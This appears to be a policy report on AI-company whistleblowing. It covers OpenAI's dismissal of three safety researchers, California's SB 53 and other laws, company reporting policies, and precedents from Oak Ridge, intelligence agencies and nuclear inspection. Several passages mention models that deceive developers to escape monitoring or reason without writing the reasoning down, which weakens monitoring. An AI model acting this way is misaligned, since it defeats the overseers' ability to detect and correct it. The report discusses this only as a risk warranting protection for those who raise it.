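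None of the three is known to have sued OpenAI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack, which he alleges resulted from a culture that put growth ahead of safety. He also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the state's inquiries. OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found. Press accounts of the suit don't connect it with the dismissals. The suit could still reveal some relevant records, because Korbak and Balesni both worked on the company's investigation of the attack.

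For now, outsiders depend on what OpenAI chooses to say. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) argues that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and so is not neutral, but the argument does not depend on the three researchers being innocent, because the public would be unable to check OpenAI's reasons even if they were excellent.

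### What the letter asked for

The three made three recommendations to OpenAI:

1. Keep the September promise to embed outside safety auditors, and don't use the dismissals as an excuse to retreat from it.
2. Preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models, and don't go ahead with developments that reduce it further while safety depends on it.
3. Support open discussion between OpenAI's safety researchers and outside organizations, and set out clearly how employees may work with them.

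In an internal memo on 7 October, the day before the letter became public, OpenAI told staff that it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Wang replied, "Let's see how that pans out." Zvi similarly says that OpenAI would have said it agreed whether or not it did.

OpenAI's public reply on monitoring also promised less than the letter had requested. The company agreed that preserving monitorability requires "an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". The letter welcomed such a commitment, but it also asked OpenAI and other developers not to proceed with harmful developments in the meantime. Supporting an industry-wide agreement does not prevent a company from building a model that is harder to monitor before the other developers sign.

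The researchers had feared that OpenAI would cut off METR, but METR was among the embedded assessors OpenAI announced in November. thezvi reports that all three researchers still saw the announcement as a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-like access. They argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to.

The November limits on Apollo's conversations with staff partly meet the request for clear rules. They are better than leaving staff to guess, though more restrictive than the rules requested in the letter. They don't cover whether a researcher may discuss monitoring with a friend at Redwood or send a draft proposal to a rival company's safety team. OpenAI does not appear to have published general rules for such contacts.

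### Whether the dismissals deter others

Whether the dismissals were justified is a separate question from whether they frightened staff whose conduct is acceptable. Those staff could be afraid even if the three researchers committed a serious breach, so the evidence of fear doesn't show that OpenAI treated the three unfairly.

The most direct evidence of fear comes from Korbak, who told the Journal that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The letter contains much the same claim. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". These reports are believable because staff are likely to confide in colleagues who have just been dismissed. But they are second-hand and come from people in dispute with the company, and nobody has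 published a survey or said how many employees feel this way.

Former employees also reacted publicly. Pamela Mishkin, who used to work at OpenAI, warned staff at every AI developer that they could lose their jobs at any moment. According to Zvi, no current employees commented. They may have been afraid, but they may equally have known too little to comment or thought the company was right.

A dismissal can deter somebody who has done nothing wrong. As a rough example, suppose an engineer wants to call an evaluator about a test that looks unreliable. She thinks there is a 1% chance that she would be fired for the call and lose $1 million in pay and equity, so her expected loss is $10,000. After the dismissals, she raises the chance to 5%, and the expected loss becomes $50,000. Most of the benefit of the call would go to other people, so she may well decide not to make it.

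If OpenAI had explained that somebody sent an outsider the design of an unreleased model, she would know that her call was nothing like that and might keep her estimate at 1%. The explanation would still deter employees tempted to send out designs, which is what a security team wants. By leaving the breach vague, OpenAI deters legitimate warnings as well as leaks.

The request to unlock personal phones may deter people further. An employee's phone could contain messages to a lawyer, a journalist or a regulator that have nothing to do with the leak under investigation. Staff who expect the company to read such messages may stop contacting any of these people. OpenAI could reduce this risk by having an independent examiner search only for messages with a named person between set dates, and report nothing else to the company.

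OpenAI's critics and its security team should both want to know how much the dismissals affected staff's willingness to speak up. The company could compare how many concerns staff raised, and how often they contacted approved outside researchers, in the months before and after the dismissals. A fall in either number would suggest that the dismissals discouraged staff, though other changes that autumn, such as OpenAI's pause in training its most capable models, might also explain it. Someone outside management could also ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they had kept a concern to themselves, and why.

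If the dismissals were unjustified, Korbak, Balesni and Wang deserve redress, which would require somebody to establish the facts. OpenAI could reduce fear among the remaining staff without waiting for that, by publishing rules that specify which topics need approval, who can give it, which apps staff may use and what happens after an honest mistake. It wouldn't have to admit anything about the three researchers to do so.

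## What whistleblower law and company policies protect

A safety researcher may have to reveal information she promised to keep secret in order to warn someone about a dangerous model. The law forbids retaliation for some reports of wrongdoing or danger, called protected disclosures, depending on what they contain and who receives them. The same memo can therefore be a protected disclosure if she sends it to an attorney general but grounds for dismissal if she sends it to a journalist.

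The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out that federal protections for private-sector staff generally cover specific kinds of wrongdoing and mostly don't cover warnings about AI safety. Staff at AI developers therefore depend heavily on state law, especially California's.

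### Who may report what under SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. The whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees for certain disclosures, or from preventing those disclosures through any rule, policy or contract, including a confidentiality agreement.

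Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harmful theft of model weights, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that the definition's scope is unclear. It could cover everyone who works on information security, or only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks.

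According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators removed contractors from the bill, so the law doesn't protect them. It doesn't protect outside evaluators either. Developers often hire contractors to attack their models in tests, so some of the people most likely to see dangerous behaviour can't rely on the law.

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a violation of SB 53's transparency rules or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. She doesn't have to be right. But a catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

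1. Give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
3. Evade the control of its developer or user.

These conditions exclude some very serious dangers. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a model that might kill hundreds of people in separate incidents may not qualify, nor may one that carries out a huge cyberattack because a person told it to. The conditions also exclude most ordinary product harms. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and not for her concerns. A danger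 to children from a chatbot would rarely meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports the problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct it. The statute doesn't define "federal authority", and the term may not include members of Congress. The law doesn't protect disclosures to the public, even in an emergency.

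Employees who are not covered have an older right, under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, to report a suspected violation of law to any government agency or to the appropriate people inside the company. SB 53 makes this right more useful by creating new duties that a company can violate. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An accountant with no safety role could therefore report that the company had skipped a test promised in its framework.

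### The anonymous channel and the burden of proof

Large developers must let covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any whom the employee accuses.

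An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause for that belief to be protected from retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone who honestly reports a weak suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under this section if the company identified and punished her. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid a company from trying to identify her.

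If she sues, she must first show that her protected disclosure probably contributed to the company's decision to punish her. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. If a court thought there was a 60% chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway for copying files, the company would probably lose. That probability would be enough in most civil disputes, but clear and convincing evidence is a considerably higher standard.

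This rule especially helps an employee whose employer had both a good and a bad reason to dismiss her. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 might benefit if their warnings to managers met the other conditions, but SB 53 doesn't protect contacts with outside safety groups. The law also came too late to help Devin Kim, whom xAI dismissed in September 2025.

The state can fine a company only $10,000 for each act of retaliation, but up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A lawsuit is a stronger deterrent because the employee can recover damages and legal fees, and can ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. When deciding whether to grant the order, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other staff.

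### Trade secrets and securities

An employee who keeps her job could still face a lawsuit for revealing a trade secret. Federal law (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)) gives her immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if she reveals the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing under seal. The immunity also covers contractors. An employer that doesn't mention the immunity in an employee's confidentiality agreement can't recover extra damages or legal fees from her in a federal trade-secret case.

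The federal immunity requires a suspected violation of law, while SB 53 also covers dangers that break no law. If a researcher gave California's attorney general a model's design to show such a danger, SB 53 could protect her from retaliation, but the federal immunity would not clearly apply. If the company sued her, the lawsuit might count as retaliation, but she could not rely on that. She would be safer if she spoke to a lawyer first and could also identify a suspected violation, such as a misleading public statement about the same danger.

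Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forbids impeding anyone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that required staff to give up whistleblower rewards. The 2024 complaint about OpenAI's exit agreements raised similar objections.

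The rule could help an AI researcher who believes her company misled investors about safety. It wouldn't help her if the company had accurately described a dangerous model to investors. Staff with a securities case also have a financial incentive that safety whistleblowers lack. Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012.

### Bills in Congress and laws in other states

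The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect reports of violations of federal law and of a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths. The standard is old, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts applying it to federal employees have not required a catastrophe before somebody may speak up. The bill would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign power steal model weights or algorithmic secrets, so it could cover a memo like the one Leopold Aschenbrenner says he wrote at OpenAI.

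Under the bill, staff could report to appropriate government officials or inside the company, but not to the media or watchdog groups. No contract could waive these rights, and an employer couldn't force a retaliation claim into private arbitration. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the original bill as covering contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues write that a later version added them.

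Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500. The defence bill was not final on 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If neither passes before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the protections.

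Congress could also weaken state protections. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable models, would bar states from setting their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). If Congress overrode SB 53's duties, employees would have fewer violations of California law to report, even if the ban on retaliation survived. A version outlined in November would let states keep laws that are more protective.

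New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models that takes effect on 1 January 2027, passed the state legislature in 2025 without its own section on retaliation. Staff in New York can use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which in some ways protects them better than SB 53. Section 740 covers contractors, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the employer has broken no law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that significant harm to one person can be enough. Employees must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as an imminent and serious danger.

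Illinois also has a frontier AI law, SB 315. The state's general Whistleblower Act protects employees who report a suspected violation of SB 315 or any other state law. Since 2025, it has also covered reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Act requires only a good-faith belief, so it may protect an employee whose evidence would be too weak in California.

*Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) describes two other bills with explicit protections for AI staff that were pending in August 2025, HB 3506 in Illinois and S1169 in New York. Neither bill is the frontier law that its state adopted. A Utah bill that would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue died in the state Senate in 2026 after the White House opposed it.

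### The European Union

From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the Act. The directive protects employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, job applicants and former workers, as well as whistleblowers' colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when they reported it and that the directive covered it. Protected reports can include reasonable suspicions about likely future violations as well as proof of past ones.

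She may report inside the company or go directly to an authority, including an EU body. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models, opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. It accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office ask follow-up questions. Someone could use it to report, for example, that a developer had not assessed a serious risk from its most capable model as the AI Act requires.

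The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. A whistleblower may go to the press if she first reported to an authority and it took no appropriate action in time, normally within three months. She may go directly to the press if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, that reporting to the authority would expose her to retaliation, or that the authority is unlikely to deal with the problem. If she meets the directive's conditions, trade-secret law doesn't make the disclosure unlawful.

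Much of this may not apply to staff in California. A researcher in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but if her American employer dismisses her for it, she will probably have to rely on American law.

### One design, four recipients

Suppose a safety researcher in California is a covered employee at a large developer. She learns that a new model can pass information from its last layer back to its first without writing it down. She reasonably believes that this could lead the company to lose control of the model, with catastrophic consequences, and that the company's public statements about monitoring are misleading. She sends a description of the design to the state attorney general, then to a company director, then to a nonprofit evaluator that has no agreement with the company, and finally to a reporter.

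| Recipient | SB 53 | Federal trade-secret immunity | Proposed federal act | EU directive, if she worked in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Protected | Applies to reporting the suspected violation | Protects reports to appropriate officials | Protects reports to the competent authority |
| Director | Probably protected | Does not apply, but is rarely needed | Probably protected | Protects internal reports |
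| Nonprofit evaluator | Not protected | Does not apply | Not protected | Only under the rules for going public |
| Reporter | Not protected | Does not apply | Not protected | Only under the rules for going public |

The attorney general is the safest recipient. The researcher should still mark the report as confidential and include only as much of the design as she needs to explain the danger. The SEC's rule would protect her only if she reported a possible securities violation to the agency.

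The statute may not protect an employee who reports to a single director. A board controls the company, but an individual director doesn't usually manage staff, so a court might have to decide whether one director is "a person with authority over" her. The statute is even less likely to cover a report to a member of an affiliated nonprofit's safety committee who isn't a director of the company. The employee can avoid this uncertainty by using the anonymous channel, whose reports must reach the directors, though perhaps only after three months. In either case, the company would have a weak trade-secret complaint, since directors owe it confidentiality and generally have a right to its records.

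An employee might not need whistleblower law to speak to an evaluator her company has appointed. At Anthropic, for example, she could tell METR's embedded team that she no longer trusted the monitoring, but the limit on sharing architectural details would stop her from explaining how the model's design had made the monitoring worse. METR could then ask Anthropic for those details.

Telling the reporter puts her at the greatest risk, and it could also undermine the protection she gained by going to the attorney general, which doesn't cover everything she does afterwards. If the company then dismisses her, it can argue that it would have dismissed anyone who gave a secret design to the press, even someone who had never gone to the attorney general. A court might well find the evidence for this clear and convincing.

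### When the company asks for her messages

An employer that suspects a leak may want to see private messages, as OpenAI did when it asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to request employees' personal social media, which it defines to include text messages, instant messages and email.

Under the section's exception for misconduct investigations, an employer may ask an employee for content it reasonably believes is relevant, and may use that content only for the investigation or a related proceeding. The exception doesn't expressly permit the employer to demand a password or make her open the account while someone watches, both of which the section otherwise forbids. A company could therefore justify asking for her August messages with a named person much more easily than browsing through her phone.

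The employer may not punish her for refusing a request that violates the section. The section doesn't protect her if she refuses a lawful request, so she may have to decide on the spot whether a request is lawful. She would do well to ask for the request in writing and for time to call a lawyer.

### What companies promise their own staff

A company can promise its staff more than the law requires. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies, reviews these promises. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* also reports scores from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, including one for how clearly a company states that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent staff from raising safety concerns.

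| Company | Published policy | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework, revised in March 2026 | 10 |
| OpenAI | Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024 and expanded in January 2026 | 7 |
| Google | No full policy as of January 2026 | 7 |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba | No full policy as of January 2026 | 0 |

The scores date from January 2026 and measure what companies have published rather than how they treat people. A company that scores zero hasn't disclosed such a protection, but it doesn't necessarily silence its staff. A company could also earn full marks for a clear promise and later break it.

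OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies such as the SEC. OpenAI also has an anonymous hotline. AIWI objects that the ban on retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding, and that the policy doesn't clearly separate investigations from the legal department, human resources or executives. An employee who accuses an executive has little reason to trust an investigation that executives control.

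AIWI also worries that OpenAI could withhold the results of an investigation by claiming attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between a company and its lawyers confidential. For example, company lawyers might investigate an employee's claim that managers ignored a failed safety test and conclude that the claim is true. If the employee later sues for retaliation, the company may be able to keep that conclusion from her and the court. The company could reduce this problem by having an independent investigator give the directors a separate factual report, and by agreeing not to treat that report as privileged.

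Anthropic's reporting rules cover breaches of the company's own safety policy, so they are less useful to an employee who thinks the policy itself allows something dangerous.

None of these policies gives staff a general right to take confidential information to an evaluator or the press after other routes fail. The "Right to Warn" signatories requested that right in 2024. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, but its proposals concerned monitoring and cybersecurity, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

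### Too little knowledge to report

Whistleblower laws protect people who have grounds for their concerns, and compartments can keep staff from getting them. Suppose an engineer outside a secret project notices that the project's model no longer appears in the monitoring team's reports. A friend on the project says he can't discuss it. The engineer may suspect that the company can no longer monitor the model, but an innocent explanation is just as likely, and she knows nothing about what the model can do. She would struggle to show reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger to more than 50 people.

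She also may not be a covered employee, because she has no responsibility for the project's risks. Managers decide who has that responsibility, so on a narrow reading of SB 53 the employer partly decides whom the law protects. A broad reading based on her general work rather than her project would avoid this result.

Dividing the evidence makes the problem worse. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerous, and two warning signs are each ten times as likely if it is. An employee who sees one sign should raise the chance to about 9%. Someone who sees both, and knows that they are independent, should raise it to about 50%. If each sign is in a different compartment, nobody may have enough evidence to feel safe reporting, although the company as a whole has plenty. (A 9% chance of a catastrophe is arguably a substantial danger in itself, but an employee might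 not want to test that argument in court.)

The two employees can't safely solve this by comparing notes. SB 53 protects a disclosure to a colleague only if the colleague has authority over the employee or is a covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. A conversation between two engineers in different compartments could therefore break the company's rules without being protected. But each could send a good-faith report to the anonymous channel, and an investigator who saw both could connect them, provided the company gives that investigator access to every compartment. Anonymity may also be weak in a small project, because a report that mentions a fact known to only six people probably came from one of them.

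The law also doesn't give an employee a general right to search for proof. The federal trade-secret immunity doesn't excuse unlawful access to the material. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), an employee who opens a file she is entitled to open doesn't commit a federal computer crime merely because her purpose is improper. Entering a part of the system that is off limits to her can still be a crime, and her employer may be able to dismiss her in either case. The EU directive goes further than US law and protects her from liability for obtaining the information unless she committed a separate crime to get it.

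Reporting a broken promise requires much less knowledge. Suppose a developer promises in its public framework that a new model will be tested by outsiders before any large internal use. An employee who knows that a thousand colleagues are using the model and that the test hasn't happened could reasonably suspect a violation without understanding the model's design. Specific public commitments therefore help people outside a compartment recognize and report a problem, whereas a promise to take "appropriate measures" gives them almost nothing to compare with what they see.

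A company can also tell staff when it has reported an incident to the state. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 gives companies a reason to do so, because employees who don't know about the report might report the incident themselves. Telling staff would reveal little that an attacker could use, and it would let those outside the project notice when a report was missing.

### Why companies want few permitted recipients

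Companies have good reasons to limit who may receive a secret. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection for whistleblowers, acknowledge that a very broad law could let disgruntled employees take important technical secrets to competitors with impunity. Even an employee with good intentions may misjudge what is safe to reveal. An official can receive a design in confidence and ask the company for its side, but a reporter may publish it, which would permanently reveal it to competitors.

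But competitors gain little from learning that a company skipped a test or that a manager ignored its result. A law could protect wider disclosure of such misconduct while requiring staff to share technical details only with an official or a cleared evaluator. Companies could object that the line isn't always clear, since describing a failed test may reveal what the model can do. An employee could ask a lawyer to check her disclosure before she sends it.

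A short list of permitted recipients is also useful only if one of them can act. The Institute for Law & AI finds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger involves no violation of law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports, has no clear power to make them change anything. A researcher could therefore follow every reporting rule and convince the official who reads her report, but the official might be unable to stop the company.

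The EU allows public disclosure when authorities fail to act or the danger is urgent, which gives companies and officials a reason to take the first report seriously. But employees must then judge whether an official response is adequate, and they may get this wrong, especially if the authority can't tell them what it is doing. Legislators who want to keep secrets out of the press could reduce the need for that judgment by giving the attorney general technical staff, the power to inspect models and a deadline for replying.

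## How classified work, nuclear regulation and banking handle the same conflict

Governments had to let outsiders check secret or dangerous work long before AI companies did. The wartime atomic bomb project, the US intelligence agencies, nuclear plants and large banks each arranged this differently, and each has a record of both successes and failures. An AI developer could copy some of their methods now, but others depend on legal powers that American regulators largely lack over AI companies.

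### Uranium at Oak Ridge

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs, considered compartmentalization the heart of its security and applied need-to-know strictly. At one wartime separation plant, managers couldn't tell operators which chemicals they were handling, according to an interview in the Nuclear Museum collection.

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, was a partial exception. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, persuaded Groves to let the scientists discuss the whole problem with one another, including at a weekly meeting. In return, they lived behind fences and let the Army read their mail, so Groves kept tight control over whom they could tell.

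The staff at Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that enriched the uranium, had no such freedom. Physicist Richard Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* describes how this almost caused a disaster. Oak Ridge kept measuring its uranium wrongly, so a Los Alamos physicist, Emilio Segrè, asked to visit. The Army at first refused because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place. When Segrè finally went, he saw workers wheeling a tank of uranium solution through the plant and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They saw no reason not to, because nobody had told them that putting too much of it together could start a chain reaction.

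The Army had dismissed the danger because its officers knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed and knew that the plant would never hold that much in purified form. They didn't know that water slows neutrons, which makes them much better at splitting uranium. In water, a small fraction of the amount needed for a bomb can start a reaction that gives off lethal radiation.

Feynman inspected the plant and found more hazards than Segrè had reported, such as boxes of uranium stacked on both sides of the same wall. The remedy was to keep the boxes apart and add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions. A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff these rules without the physics behind them. Feynman replied that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff understood how it worked, and the colonel agreed. The staff then did their own calculations and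 redesigned the plant so that a single stuck valve would not let uranium build up, which a list of rules from Los Alamos could hardly have ensured for every valve.

Feynman told this story decades later and liked to entertain, so the dialogue may not be exact. But the physics is right, and the story is good evidence that strict need-to-know can hide a danger from everyone in a position to prevent it. The physicists could have corrected the officers' wrong assumption, but the two groups weren't supposed to share what they knew. Segrè had come about the measurements and found the problem by luck.

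Feynman's other example is weaker. He ran a group of young technicians who had finished three calculations in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they finished nine calculations in three months. Knowing the purpose of the work probably helped, because they began inventing better methods. But Feynman had also just replaced a distracted supervisor, and the group had learned to run several calculations at once.

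Wider access also carried a security risk. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, was passing the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union. Strict compartments might have limited what he learned about his colleagues' work, but he would still have known his own, which was valuable. George Koval, another Soviet spy, had a safety job monitoring radiation at Oak Ridge that gave him access to much of the site. Supporters of strict need-to-know could fairly cite him as evidence that overseers need careful vetting.

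The colonel gave the facts about the hazard to the people who had to manage it and kept the bomb's design secret. An AI developer could do much the same by telling everyone who runs a new model that its written reasoning may be incomplete, without explaining how it trained the model. This is harder when the design is itself the hazard, as it may be with an architecture that lets a model reason without writing. Oak Ridge also had an advantage that AI companies lack, because everyone involved answered to the same government and one officer could settle the matter on the spot.

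### Channels for intelligence staff

Staff at US intelligence agencies can't legally take classified information to the press, so Congress gave them a way to bring it to Congress. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, traces the rules for the Congressional Research Service. The ordinary whistleblower law for federal employees excludes intelligence staff. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 instead lets them report an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse, a violation of law or a false statement to Congress, in these steps:

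1. The employee complains to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog with a legal duty to investigate.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible and, if so, sends it to the head of the agency.
3. The head of the agency has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees, with any comments.
4. If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible or doesn't pass it on accurately, the employee may go to the committees directly. She must first notify the head of the agency and follow that person's instructions for protecting classified material.

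Despite its name, the Act did not protect anyone from retaliation. President Obama introduced specific protection in 2012 with Presidential Policy Directive 19, and Congress wrote it into law in 2014. The directive also forbids agencies to punish whistleblowers by revoking their security clearances, which in this field usually means losing their jobs. Congress extended protection to more contractors in 2018. An agency can defend itself by showing that it would more likely than not have taken the same action without the whistleblowing, an easier test than AI developers face under California's SB 53.

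The fourth step lets the head of an agency delay a complaint, even one about themselves. In May 2025, an intelligence employee filed a complaint involving Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. It alleged that somebody had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons and that an agency's lawyers had failed to refer a possible crime to the Justice Department. The inspector general at the time found that the first allegation did not appear credible and couldn't assess the second. The employee still wanted to tell Congress, but the security instructions had to come from Gabbard's office. According to Bertrand (2026), in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence*, the inspector general's office asked for them at least monthly from June.

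Congressional leaders saw the complaint in February 2026, more than eight months after the employee filed it and just as news of it broke. Gabbard said in December that she had not known about the problem. CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay* (2026) attributes the delay to disputes over classification, a government shutdown and turnover in her office. The new inspector general doubted that the allegations met the definition of an urgent concern, and the Republican chair of the House committee said they were not credible. Both may well have been right, but a true complaint could have been delayed in the same way without Congress knowing it existed.

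Audit results are also mixed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, examined six intelligence inspectors general in *Whistleblower Protection* (2020). Their offices received 5,794 complaints in two years and opened 960 investigations, about one for every six complaints. Closed cases took an average of 113 days at the fastest office and 410 at the slowest, and the 87 cases still open in August 2019 had been open for an average of 589 days. Three of the six offices didn't consistently document that they had kept people who alleged retaliation informed. The agencies accepted all 23 of GAO's recommendations and have since carried out many of them.

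Much worse figures appear in a draft report that the intelligence community's inspector general abandoned. Six agencies considered 190 claims of retaliation between 2010 and 2016 and found for the whistleblower in one, after 742 days, according to *U.S. Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation*. Many of the claims may have been weak, and nobody finished checking the draft. But if even one claim in 20 was justified, the agencies should have upheld nine or ten.

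Inspectors general also depend on the people they oversee for their jobs. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that President Trump has fired nearly 20 inspectors general across the government. An employee deciding whether to report a powerful official has to consider whether the inspector general will still be in office when the investigation ends.

Classification is no reason to withhold a fact from an inspector general, and an AI developer could copy this arrangement by letting staff take complaints to someone cleared to hear any secret. To avoid the flaw in the fourth step, it should ensure that no executive can delay a complaint by deciding how staff may send it. The 1998 Act also excludes differences of opinion about policy. A similar exclusion at an AI developer could rule out many warnings, because they are disagreements over how much risk is acceptable.

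### When leak detection finds whistleblowers

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after the Army analyst Chelsea Manning gave WikiLeaks a huge number of classified documents. The order required agencies that handle classified information on computers to set up insider-threat programs. It forbids using these programs to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects.

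Critics doubted that agencies would keep the two apart. The news company McClatchy reported in 2013 that a Pentagon strategy for its program equated leaking with helping the country's enemies, and that some agencies encouraged staff to report colleagues for signs such as stress or financial trouble. A whistleblower under pressure at work may show the same signs. Senator Chuck Grassley said in 2014 that when his staff asked the FBI how its program would protect whistleblowers, officials suggested that whistleblowers would have to register, and then cut the meeting short.

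The clearest evidence that the worry was justified comes from the CIA. In 2014, the intelligence community's inspector general notified Congress that CIA security staff had picked up emails involving congressional staff about pending whistleblower complaints. The security staff found the emails during routine monitoring of government computers, not by targeting whistleblowers. Monitoring that covers everything will also cover protected disclosures, even if the order forbids it. Preventing this requires changing the monitoring system itself, for example by excluding messages to the inspector general from routine searches and having someone outside the security team check that they are excluded.

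Need-to-know rules can also help whistleblowers by keeping their names secret. GAO found that from 2016 to 2018, staff in the Pentagon inspector general's office could open many restricted whistleblower files they didn't need for their work (Government Executive, *Pentagon Watchdogs Allowed Some Improper Access to Whistleblower Files*, 2019). An AI developer that limits access to its model designs can limit access to complaints in the same way.

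AI developers monitor staff for the same reasons that agencies do, but no executive order limits the developers' monitoring. A developer could publish a promise that its security team will not search for staff messages to regulators, lawyers, the company's hotline or an embedded evaluator, and could let an outsider audit compliance.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, has stationed inspectors at plants since the late 1970s. These resident inspectors work at the site every day, and NRC rules require the plant's owner to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Inspectors must follow the plant's security and radiation rules. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks them to. The NRC pays the inspectors and limits how long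 they can stay at one plant, so they don't become too close to the people they inspect.

These inspectors have "employee-like access" by law, and the owner can't negotiate over which rooms they see. Their agency, the NRC, can also act on what they find. In 1987, it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

Even so, inspectors can miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Resident NRC inspectors had worked there for years without catching it. The NRC also had the power to order a shutdown for inspection but let the owner postpone it, and the agency's inspector general concluded that it did so largely to spare the company the cost.

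### Dissent inside the regulator

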